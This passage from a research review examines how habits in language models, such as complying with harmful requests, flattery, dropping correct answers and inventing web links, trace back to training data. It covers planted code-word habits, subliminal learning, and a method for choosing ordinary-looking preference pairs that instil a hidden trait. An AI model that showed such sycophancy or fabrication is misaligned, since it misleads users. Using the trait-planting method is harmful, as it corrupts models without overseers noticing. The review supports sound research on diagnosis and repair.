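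To attribute the changes, Li and colleagues used a different loss in the influence formula for each stage: the word-prediction loss for SFT, the Bradley-Terry loss for the reward model, and the DPO loss for DPO. Each test case paired a model's answers from before and after the stage. For reinforcement learning, they scored training pairs by their influence on the reward model, because the language model doesn't learn from them directly. These scores leave out anything the optimiser adds.

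Li and colleagues divided each score by the largest one in the dataset and averaged the results, so that an average of 1 would mean every pair contributed equally and in the direction of the observed change. For the two largest models, the averages ranged from −0.018 to 0.124. They regard the match between these averages and the benchmark changes as support for the method, but the support is weak because a single extreme pair can shrink a whole dataset's average, which makes averages hard to compare. They suggest removing the most harmful pairs but did not retrain a model without them.

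### Comparing directions inside the model

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, examines a behaviour that no one had planted in the model. The paper comes from Goodfire, a company that develops tools for inspecting neural networks. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, began complying with certain harmful requests when they came with an instruction about the form of the answer. It still refused the same requests without that instruction.

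The method represents both the change in behaviour and each training pair as a direction in the model's internal state:

b = average over test prompts of [h(answer after DPO) − h(answer before DPO)]

v = h(chosen answer) − h(rejected answer)

score = (b · v) / (|b| |v|)

Here h is the vector of the model's internal activations on an answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. All the vectors come from the model before DPO, so b reflects the difference between the answers rather than between two networks. The score is the cosine of the angle between b and v. It is 1 if the pair pushes exactly in the direction of the change, 0 if the two are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

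Xiao and Aranguri averaged b over 150 machine-written prompts on which the earlier model refused and the later one complied. They then scored all 378,000 pairs in the DPO data. In the highest-scoring pairs, the chosen answer complied with an objectionable request and the rejected one refused. In the lowest-scoring pairs, it was the other way round.

To test the ranking, they changed the data and repeated DPO from the same starting point. They measured the behaviour on 120 prompts from real users' conversations, which had not been used to build b.

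| Change to the DPO data | Reduction in the behaviour | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | None found in mathematics, instruction-following or refusal of safe requests |
| Swap the labels on the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 78% | Slightly worse at mathematics |
| Remove the data from four of the 20 models that wrote answers | 84% | None found in mathematics |

Removing pairs according to two other rankings also reduced the behaviour. One ranking used GPT-5-mini's ratings of how much more toxic the chosen answer was than the rejected one, and the other used an approximation to influence functions. Both reduced the behaviour more than the activation method did when Xiao and Aranguri removed the fewest pairs, but less when they removed 30,000. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the activation method, once b was available, compared with $320 for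 the influence approximation and $500 for GPT-5-mini.

Xiao and Aranguri take the success of swapping as a sign that the data contains systematically mislabelled pairs. But swapping would probably have worked better than removal whether or not the original labels were right, because removing a pair only takes away a push towards compliance, while swapping its labels also adds a push towards refusal. The content of the pairs is better evidence of mislabelling, though some of the top-ranked requests ask for crude humour about public figures, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a model should refuse them.

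Activation methods need the model from before and after training, and prompts on which the two differ, but they don't need a Hessian. *Concept Influence* (2026) shows that simple methods of this kind approximate an influence calculation to first order and run more than ten times faster. But the cosine ignores the length of v, so a pair of answers that differ slightly can count as much as a pair that differ greatly. Averaging over a whole answer also dilutes a habit confined to a few words.

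A habit spread thinly over the data, as flattery seems to be, is even harder to remove this way. According to a summary by Nautiyal, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that filtering out flattery by activation scores would remove much of the preference data.

### Why retraining is the decisive test

An attribution score predicts how the model would change if the training data were different, and only training on different data can test that prediction. Influence functions estimate the effect of very small changes in a pair's weight, but a developer usually wants to remove thousands of pairs at once. In the one-parameter example, removing 200 of the 600 pairs that favour length leaves 400 on each side, so w falls to zero. The influence formula predicts 0.07, because it multiplies the effect of removing the first pair by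 200. With millions of parameters and approximations to H, the error can be much larger.

Redundancy causes a different failure, because if thousands of pairs teach the same habit, the model may learn it just as well without the few hundred ranked highest. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that in several recent studies of language models, influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. For most habits that a later OLMo model picked up from its SFT data, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* found that filtering by attribution scores did no better than filtering at random.

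Retraining itself needs a comparison with random removal, because a smaller or differently balanced dataset can change a model's behaviour whichever pairs are missing. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, lack that comparison. Their method, SMDA, first fits a simple regression that predicts how likely a small Llama model is to refuse a prompt from 75 SAE features. It then simulates one training step on each example and calculates how the regression's weights would change:

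ΔW ≈ U⁻¹(ΔXᵀY + XᵀΔY − ΔU·W)

X holds the features for a set of test prompts, Y holds the log-probabilities of refusing them, and W holds the weights. U is XᵀX plus a small constant on the diagonal, which keeps the weights from growing too large. The formula separates an example's effect on how the model represents prompts (ΔX) from its effect on how likely the model is to refuse them (ΔY).

This can reveal side effects that a single score would miss. One training example paired a request for a story about murdering a warthog with a refusal. It made the model more likely to refuse violent requests, but also more likely to refuse requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, and less likely to refuse requests about copyright. Each of the 200 examples was a prompt with one answer, so the method has yet to be tried on preference pairs.

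Habibi and colleagues had people review the examples that the method flagged, then retrained the model without the ones they judged to be miscalibrated. Accuracy in refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones rose from 79.5% to 84%, or nine more correct decisions on a test of 200 prompts. The model had scored 85% before this training, so the filtering mostly restored the accuracy lost in training. Removing examples automatically, without human review, raised accuracy by only half a point. The regression is also only a rough approximation of the model. It predicted refusals correctly just 64–70% of the time, and on one of the three test sets, always guessing the more common outcome would have done almost as well.

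### When the model writes its own training answers

Reinforcement learning complicates tracing because the model keeps writing new answers and learning from them, so there is no fixed list of pairs to rank. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tests gradient-based attribution in this setting with a tool called BehaviorTrace. He used a short round of supervised fine-tuning to introduce a habit into a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, he added a reward bonus to about half the answers that contained "QZXBT".

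The boosted answers strengthened the habit. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without them lowered the rate of the code word by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other answers at random did not change the rate.

Nautiyal then checked whether attribution could find the boosted answers. Each method ranked all the answers, and he took as many from the top as there were boosted ones. The table gives the share of the selected answers that had received the bonus.

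| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the code word | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Size of the gradient alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The attribution methods did more than four times as well as chance, but ranking by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the code word, worked about equally well (second row). The training algorithm compares several answers to the same prompt and learns only when their rewards differ. The bonus created such differences, so the steps in which it applied had larger gradients. The attribution methods had found the steps in which the model was learning, but within those steps they picked out the boosted answers no better than chance.

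Scoring each answer separately was inconclusive. By the time of the analysis, the model produced the code word so readily that answers without it were improbable, and a measure of fluency identified the habit at least as well as the gradients did. With fluency held constant, the AUC was 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 in the three runs. When the second model wrote a new set of answers, its AUC fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is consistent with chance.

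The strength of the habit also varied between the three models, which produced the code word in response to 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts despite identical settings. A habit that weakens after a single retraining might therefore have weakened without any change to the data. Nautiyal recommends several runs, and a comparison with rankings based only on gradient size and fluency. He tested one small model and one artificial habit, and did not test activation methods. The gradients of the code word itself did point consistently in the right direction, so scoring short passages instead of whole answers may work better for habits with recognisable wording.

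### Predicting habits before training

If pairs push a model in measurable directions, a developer could in principle add up the pushes before training to see which habits to expect. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, also from Goodfire, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried this on Dolci, the preference data for OLMo 3. Dolci contains about 260,000 pairs, none of them labelled by human annotators.

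The team first trained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on Dolci's SFT data, and trained an SAE on that model's internal state. The pipeline then has four steps:

1. Group features that tend to occur together, such as those for religious topics or for refusals.
2. Group pairs whose answers contain similar features, ignoring which answer was chosen.
3. In each group of pairs, measure how much more often each group of features appears in chosen answers than in rejected ones, and subtract the same figure for the rest of the data.
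4. Keep the results that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

Suppose that, in one group of pairs, web links appear in 30% of chosen answers and 10% of rejected ones, while in the rest of the data the figures are 12% and 10%. The differences are 20 and 2 points, so the preference for links is 18 points stronger in that group. Subtracting the second difference matters because chosen answers may be longer overall and so contain more of almost everything.

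A second version of the pipeline starts by selecting prompts that share a theme, then looks for features that the labels favour on those prompts but not on others. This can distinguish data that rewards refusing dangerous requests from data that rewards refusing ordinary ones.

To check the forecasts, the researchers trained the model with DPO and compared its answers before and after. The first version's forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much different features changed (R² = 0.9). The second version reached an R² of 0.58. Its groups often contain only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs.

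The 0.9 in Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, shows that features favoured by the labels grew on prompts like those in training. This is roughly what the DPO formula of Moya and colleagues predicts when features vary independently. The announcement presents the figure as accuracy in predicting behaviour, which is broader than the test supports. The same SAE supplied both the forecast and the measurement, and the test prompts came from Dolci itself, so the figure doesn't show that the method can forecast a habit described in words on unfamiliar questions. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result, since it is building the method into Silico, a platform for model developers.

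The named habits are more informative than the overall correlation. Among them were two that ordinary tests would probably have missed:

- General tests of flattery showed little change after DPO. But when users asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics, the trained model praised them, while the earlier model had replied neutrally.
- On sensitive topics, the trained model gave many more web links. The researchers checked some by hand and found that nearly all were invented.

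Someone who looked only at the average flattery score would have concluded that the data had no effect on flattery. The pipeline also found pairs that rewarded complying with harmful requests, often ones framed as fiction, and models trained on Dolci did become less likely to refuse such requests.

Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026), in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, used the activation differences between chosen and rejected answers to make a similar forecast for the values that OLMo 3 expresses. Their predicted order of changes during DPO correlated with the actual order at 0.741. Most of this correlation came from the model refusing less often. If many values rise or fall with refusal, forecasting that one change correctly puts most of the list in the right order. The result is useful to a developer worried about refusals, but it is weaker evidence that the data can reveal many separate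 values.

### Repairs that only partly worked

Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways to stop a model learning an unwanted habit from the data. They removed pairs or words that expressed it, subtracted a penalty from the reward, shifted the model's internal state during training, or added an instruction to show the habit during training and left it out afterwards. In the last two methods, the shift or the instruction already accounts for the habit during training, so there is less pressure on the model to learn it.

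The team first tested the repairs on planted habits, including the habit of mentioning goblins that had troubled OpenAI. To plant that one, they rewrote 5% of the SFT answers and supplied new preference pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts, with goblins in the chosen answers. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half its answers to unrelated questions. All four repairs reduced this considerably. However, the test favoured the repairs, because the team knew what it had planted and had prepared separate examples of it to guide them.

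The habits that nobody had planted were harder to remove. The best repair reduced the invented links, the flattery about physics and two other habits on average. Only the reduction in links was statistically significant, and links were still more common than before DPO. When the researchers targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds usually declined too, so many of the repairs were affecting formatted style in general.

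One of the other two habits, writing a peculiar kind of crude fan fiction, persisted even when the researchers filtered out the matching preference pairs. They found far more examples of it in the SFT data. The other habit, general flattery, was also high before DPO began. A stronger penalty reduced it only to about that level, as the calculation by Shapira and colleagues would predict, and a very strong penalty made the model worse at other tasks.

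All this work depended on access that outsiders rarely have. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) says it publishes the individual chosen and rejected answers, the intermediate models and the training recipes. Goodfire could therefore change one part of the process and compare the result with the official model.

### From the pair to the reason for its label

A successful retraining run shows that certain pairs taught the habit, but not why those pairs were labelled as they were. Dolci had no human rater to be impressed by official-looking links, although Goodfire describes the invented links as a case where the model learned "what helpfulness looks like to a rater". GPT-4.1, which judged some of the pairs, may have preferred answers with links. Other pairs were labelled without any judging, by simply favouring a large model's answer over a small one's, and the large model may have added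 more links. Sorting the pairs that taught the habit by how they were labelled would show which explanation is right.

A similar question arises for OLMo 2. Following the Tülu 3 recipe, twenty language models wrote the answers and a model judge chose between them. If the judge's rubric covered helpfulness and following instructions but not harm, the judge correctly applied it by preferring the compliant answer. Swapping those labels would weaken the habit, but new data would have the same fault until someone changed the rubric.

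When the labels come from humans, the flagged pairs can help narrow down the cause if the developer has kept records of how each label was produced. If 5% of annotators labelled half of the flagged pairs, and they judged the same kinds of prompt as everyone else, their working habits or training are worth checking. If the share of flagged pairs jumped in the week that the guidelines changed, the new wording is the more likely cause. If most of the flagged answers came from a few models, the problem may be in the response pool.

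Xiao and Aranguri sorted pairs this way when they tested leaving out the data from four models. This reduced the unwanted behaviour more than removing the top-ranked pairs did, although it also removed many unrelated pairs. The result suggests that the choice of models that wrote the answers was part of the cause, which a ranking of individual pairs would not have shown.

These records don't show whether an annotator skimmed or sincerely wanted more detail. To find out, the developer could show the same annotators the same pairs again, give them more time, and ask for their reasons. Those who skimmed would often change their choice, while those who wanted detail would usually repeat it.

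## Habits that do not come from the labels

A model can flatter users, hedge or overuse bold text even when no annotator favoured such answers. This is the most serious objection to inferring what annotators favoured from a model's behaviour. These habits may come from the language model that training started from, from the models that wrote the compared answers, or from the role of a helpful assistant, which seems to bring habits of its own.

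### Values inherited from the base model

Every reward model starts as a language model that already assigns some words higher probabilities than others. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues tested whether these initial differences still affected ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and the others on Meta's Llama. They used 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as the answer. Then they compared the ranks of two groups of words from psychological research. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

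The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the models scored answers to a question about the worst thing ever. The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from the Gemma models included five communion words and no agency words. The Llama models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so both families gave high scores to communion words such as "love" and "friendship".

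These ten models had learned from different preference data, so their labels might explain the difference. But the same pattern appeared in the original Gemma and Llama language models before any preference training. Christian and colleagues also applied the formula for recovering a reward from two policies, treating Llama as if someone had made it by tuning Gemma. For a word with probability p under Gemma and q under Llama, they calculated

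½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

The first factor keeps rare words from dominating. If a word's probability rises from 0.001% to 0.1%, the log difference is 4.6 but the score is only 0.002. A rise from 10% to 50% gives a smaller log difference, 1.6, but a much higher score, 0.48.

"Freedom" had the highest score, and only a formatting symbol scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of various sizes. Nobody trained Gemma to become Llama, so this recovered "reward" doesn't describe anyone's feedback. The formula yields a reward for any two models, so an outsider who starts from the wrong base policy will get a reward that looks just as plausible.

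The researchers then trained new reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same data and settings for both. They used two datasets. Skywork has about 77,000 pairs, mostly labelled by machine. Unified Feedback pools public datasets with labels from both people and models, and the researchers took between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from it.

On the Skywork data, the two reward models started far apart and moved towards each other. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The labels therefore had an effect, but the gap stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Larger datasets reduced it further, and the researchers estimate that mitigating it takes roughly 100,000 pairs. The human-labelled part of the Skywork collection is less than a tenth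 of that size.

Even 100,000 preference pairs may not be enough to remove the differences that reward models inherit from their base models. After that much training, reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly from each other after more than 630,000 pairs, though the training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities.

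Two companies could therefore buy the same 50,000 labels, start from different base models and get reward models with different values. Someone comparing the resulting chatbots might wrongly conclude that the companies had hired different kinds of labellers. The experiments tested one-word answers about abstract values, so they don't show how far this extends to length or hedging. Fein and colleagues' results for the Skywork reward models hint that the base model matters for flattery too.

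### Flattery carried by the models that wrote the answers

Blank, Ying and colleagues show that training on Dolci, the machine-labelled preference data for OLMo 3, made the model much more likely to give up a correct answer (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*).

The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model tested could answer. After a model answered, the researchers challenged it in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 gave up its correct answer 12.5% of the time after SFT and 31.6% after DPO. Training on only the Qwen pairs, in which Qwen3 32B always wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one, raised the rate to 38.1% (the paper's text says 35%). Training on only the GPT-judged pairs raised it to 21.1%.

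The explanation follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose model C writes every chosen answer and model R writes every rejected one. Someone who sees answers y₁ and y₂ without labels can work out the probability that C wrote y₁:

P(C wrote y₁) = p_C(y₁)·p_R(y₂) / [p_C(y₁)·p_R(y₂) + p_R(y₁)·p_C(y₂)] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

where r(y) = log[p_C(y) / p_R(y)]

The reward that best fits the labels is therefore the log-ratio of the two writers' probabilities. It is high for anything C is more likely to write than R, whether or not it is better. To apply this to flattery, Blank and colleagues replaced the probabilities with the rates at which C and R give up correct answers, s_C and s_R, and used ln(s_C/s_R) to predict the trained model's rate. With Qwen3 32B as C (13.6%) and Qwen3 0.6B as R (0.6%), the log-ratio is 3.1.

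The researchers had nine models from three families write new answers to the same prompts, then trained a separate student on each of 15 new combinations. The log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76, ρ = 0.83). The table shows some of the combinations. Without DPO, the rate was 12.5%.

| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | Log-ratio | Student gives way |
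|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | 0.2 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 4B | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B | −3.1 | 0.6% |

Reversing the labels on the original Qwen pairs reduced the rate from 38.1% to 0.6%, which is strong evidence that the contrast between the two writers caused the increase. It is less clear that their difference in flattery was responsible. Larger models usually gave way more often, so size and flattery are hard to separate. Across the published results for single pairs of writers, the log-ratio of the writers' sizes fits the students' rates at least as well as the difference in flattery does, with an R² of about 0.8. The two measures disagree for the OLMo 2 pair, where flattery predicts the outcome correctly, and for Qwen3 14B and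 4B, where size does. Some other difference that correlates with size may therefore contribute.

The result also depends on how the user objects. In six further challenges, the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "But isn't the answer B?" OLMo 3 already gave way to these 97.5% of the time before DPO, and DPO barely changed the rate. Qwen3 32B gave way to them slightly less often than Qwen3 0.6B (54% against 59%), so its much greater tendency to give way appears only when the user doesn't suggest an alternative.

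Little in the pairs predicted their effect on the trained model. Only 4% were conversations with more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs, none of which showed a model abandoning a right answer. Without access to the labels, a Claude model classified 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with a view the user had expressed. When only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false premise, that answer was chosen just 10.6% of the time. Under Shapira and colleagues' theory, labels like these should make a model less likely to agree with false beliefs. The theory could still be right, because accepting a false premise differs from dropping a correct answer under pressure, and no pair directly compared dropping a correct answer with keeping it.

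The same could happen with human annotators. If they correctly picked the better of the same Qwen answers, they would mostly pick the larger model's, and the student could still learn to give way. The effect would probably be weaker if many models had written the answers, as in the GPT-judged pairs, because no single model would have written most of the chosen ones. Blank and colleagues suggest taking chosen and rejected answers from writers that flatter equally often, which would help even when every label is right.

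### Subliminal learning

Earlier work had shown that a trait can pass between models through data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard anything that isn't a number and train a student model on the lists. The student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

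Nief and colleagues found that this effect appeared with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters, but not when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given before a conversation. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt from its training. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, close to the 8.9% for a model without this training.

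Preference pairs seem to carry hidden traits more reliably. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to pick ordinary-looking pairs that together produce a chosen trait. It starts with an instruction s that describes the trait, such as an instruction to yield to social pressure, and measures how much s changes a model's preference between the two answers to a prompt x:

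w = [log p(chosen | x, s) − log p(rejected | x, s)] − [log p(chosen | x) − log p(rejected | x)]

If the log-probability of the chosen answer exceeds that of the rejected one by 1.0 without the instruction and by 1.5 with it, w is 0.5. The pairs with the highest w push the model in the same direction as the instruction would, even if their content seems unrelated to it.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied this selection to Tulu 2.5, a public mix of human-labelled and machine-labelled preference data. Training on the selected pairs made several different student models more flattering or more misaligned than training on random pairs did, whereas the effects of classical subliminal learning don't transfer to different models. The paper also searches for the instruction that best explains a set of pairs, which could help a developer describe a hidden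 trait.

Blank and colleagues found that the selection method worked on Tulu 2.5, but on OLMo 3's Qwen pairs, the 25,000 pairs it ranked highest produced hardly more flattery than 25,000 random ones. They conclude that nearly every Qwen pair carries a little of the signal, so no subset carries much more than the rest. Their case also differs from the number lists because the answers were ordinary text that clearly differed in quality, and the trait passed from Qwen models to students in other families.

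### Habits that come with the assistant role

Some habits appear before preference training and are hard to trace even at that earlier stage. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied seven of these habits in OLMo 3, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning politically liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

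The pair started from the OLMo 3 checkpoint just before SFT and trained it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data for the model's reasoning version. For each habit, they ranked the examples with four kinds of attribution method: a language model as judge, a probe, activation differences and influence functions. They then removed the top 10% or 25%, trained the model again, and compared it with one trained after removing examples at random.

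For most habits, targeted removal rarely did better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but removing the top-ranked 10% of examples didn't make the model use such wording less often. Rosser and Lee also deleted the bold markup from the examples, but the trained model used bold in as many answers as before.

Training the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, still produced most of the habits, though bold text and validating feelings were less prominent. Refusal did not increase. It was also the one habit that targeted removal clearly reduced, and adding the top-ranked refusal examples to the coding data brought it back.

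To check that their methods could work, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. They then removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest.

| Method | Removed examples that were risky advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
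| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0% |

The methods can find a bad source, so faulty methods alone don't explain the failures. But this task was easier, because the harmful examples made up half the data, came from one place and shared a topic.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits as part of the role of an assistant, and that almost any chat-style training brings the role out. Before SFT, OLMo 3 had been through mid-training on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and instructions. These included data for Tülu 3, much of which the developers later reused for SFT. Starting the earlier model's reasoning with "Okay," was enough to bring it closer to the trained model on most habits, though again not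 on refusal.

They also consider that SFT may still teach the habits, through faint signals spread over all the examples. Removing a tenth of the data would have much the same result under either explanation. To reduce the influence of mid-training, they repeated part of the experiment with a still earlier version of OLMo 3. Removal then worked somewhat better, especially for the habit of validating feelings, which suggests that mid-training explains some of the failures.

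The experiment has important limits. It used a small sample of SFT examples rather than preference pairs, and trained only low-rank additions to the model. The resulting model was also a poor assistant, giving usable, in-role answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3.

One reader of the post ran a quick replication with Claude's help and reported that removing bold text from the right data did reduce the habit. This reader said the original test had changed only the coding examples. The untrained model in the replication also used bold in 69% of answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment. If this reader is right, the bold-text result is much less surprising. Another reader had seen a hidden preference remain in a related experiment after every suspicious example was removed, and suggested that both explanations might be partly right, with faint cues throughout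 the data bringing out a particular role.

A team at Google DeepMind reports a similar finding for Gemini. Most of the safety-relevant properties the team examined seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team was surprised by this and warns against assuming that it holds for other models.

### Why some habits can be traced and others can't

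Xiao and Aranguri, by contrast, greatly reduced an unwanted behaviour in OLMo 2 by leaving out preference pairs. They studied DPO, while Rosser and Lee studied SFT, but the stage of training can't fully explain the different results. Blank and colleagues used the same activation method on DPO data, removed up to 60,000 pairs, and saw no reduction in flattery. At the SFT stage, removing data affected refusal but not the other habits.

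How broad the habit is seems to matter more. In OLMo 2, the preference pairs most responsible for the behaviour visibly rewarded complying over refusing, and refusal examples are also easy to recognise. But giving way to a sceptical user, or presenting both sides of an issue, can come from a general way of answering that appears on any subject.

A broad habit can also have far more training examples than the model needs to learn it. When Blank and colleagues trained on random samples of the Qwen pairs, the rate of giving way rose with the size of the sample:

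| Random Qwen pairs | Student gives way |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

There were about 125,000 such pairs, so even if all 60,000 removed pairs had been among them, about 65,000 would have remained. If those were typical, they would have been enough for a rate of nearly 30%. Filtering could have worked only if the removed pairs had been much more influential than the rest.

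A failed trace therefore leaves several possible causes. Annotators might favour flattery slightly in every pair, the writers might differ slightly in every pair, or the model might already have had the habit. A habit can also spread beyond the setting that produced it, so an outsider may notice it somewhere other than where it began. OpenAI's goblin habit, for example, spread outside the Nerdy personality.

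### Checks that separate the explanations

A developer can distinguish these causes by changing one part of the process at a time. The table shows the results each cause would produce if it acted alone.

| Cause of the habit | Same labels, another base model | Same answers, flipped labels | Same prompts, another response pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' preferences | Grows from both starting points | Shrinks | Grows if the new answers differ in it |
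| Base model | Differs with the starting model | Mostly stays | Mostly stays |
| Models that wrote the answers | Grows from both starting points | Shrinks | Changes with the writers |
| Assistant role | Appears wherever the model knows the role | Still appears | Still appears |

A developer who changes the base model needs to measure the habit before and after training. The Llama and Gemma reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* moved towards each other during training, which showed that the labels had some influence. They still ended up with different values, so measuring them only after training would have suggested that the labels had little influence.

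Flipping the labels tests whether the contrast between chosen and rejected answers matters. It doesn't show whether a bias came from the annotators or the response pool, because it reverses every difference between the answers, including those the annotators ignored. It can also damage the model. After Blank and colleagues flipped the Qwen labels, accuracy on the full set of multiple-choice questions was 39.3%, compared with 57.7% with the original labels, partly because the model adopted the small model's wordy style and ran out of space before answering. Assigning the labels at random would do less damage, and any habit that still grew couldn't come from anyone's preference between the answers.

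Changing the response pool is the best way to separate the annotators' influence from that of the models that wrote the answers. Blank and colleagues did something close to this with Tülu 3. DPO on the original data lowered the rate of giving way from 11.4% to 7.0%. When they kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models, DPO raised it to 27.0%. However, the labelling method changed along with the pool, because the labels now depended on which model wrote each answer instead of on a model judge.

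A developer using human annotators could keep the same people and guidelines but have a single model write both answers in every pair, so that the chosen and rejected answers could not differ because they came from different sources. If training on those pairs still made a model more flattering, the annotators' choices would be the more likely cause, though they might have favoured flattering answers only because those answers were also better in some other way.

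The developer could test for habits that come with the assistant role by training on unrelated material, as Rosser and Lee did with coding problems. Measuring the habit in the base policy is the easiest check, since it needs no training.

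## Whether diagnosis leads to better feedback

A developer who has traced a habit to its source can relabel existing pairs, change how annotators work or change the answers they compare. Some evidence supports each repair, but most of it comes from reward models, simulations and simple games, and little from finished chatbots.

### Reversing votes against refusals

Movva and colleagues found that Arena voters strongly disfavoured refusals, even proper refusals of toxic requests, and tested a way to correct the data. They ranked the pairs by the strength of the refusal feature and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the highest-ranked pairs, without having anyone judge them again. They then trained 3-billion-parameter Llama reward models on the original votes and on versions with up to 1,000 pairs swapped.

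On the safety part of RewardBench 2, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. (The "+37%" in the paper's abstract is the difference in percentage points.) Guessing would give 25%, so the original reward model had learned to score unsafe answers higher. The repaired model still picked the safe answer less than half the time. Scores for other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, changed by less than the margin of error.

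This is good evidence that the swapped votes mattered. It is weaker evidence for the method that found them, because refusals are easy to find without it. Movva's team also had a language model pick out explicit refusals, which appeared in 8.8% of the pairs. Swapping the votes on a sample of those pairs would have been a useful comparison. The team did not train a chatbot either. One tuned on the swapped votes might refuse more harmless requests, as OpenAI's model did when its training data contained too few refusals marked as bad.

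The swapped votes were probably not mistakes, since someone who asks for toxic text and votes for the model that supplies it most likely preferred that answer. The swapped label is therefore wrong about what the voter wanted, but it can still be the right label to train on. The voter judged only whether the answer was welcome, while a developer also has to consider people the answer could harm, who had no vote. This argument is weaker for sexual roleplay between a consenting adult and a chatbot. Arena voters wanted that too, and answers that avoided it had a win rate 14 points lower. A developer may decide not to offer it, but that would be a policy decision rather than a correction of errors in the data.

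Swapping votes is harder to defend in a public ranking, which readers take as a record of what visitors liked. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the Arena ratings of 30 models with the swapped votes, 16 moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Publishing both versions, as LMSYS did with style control, would let readers see how much swapping votes changes the ratings.

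On matters of taste, a developer may be able to follow each person's preference instead of overruling anyone. Movva and colleagues also fitted a separate preference for prose or lists to each of the busier annotators in Community Alignment. Fitting it on 16 of a person's conversations raised the AUC for predicting that person's other choices by up to 1.1 points. The gain is small, but it came from a single feature, and the developer can choose not to personalise features such as political views.

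### Guiding an annotator towards an expert

Relabelling repairs the data a developer already has, but the next batch will have the same fault unless the annotators or their task change. Min and colleagues tested whether influence scores could help an annotator judge more like an expert. Both the annotator and the expert were simulated.

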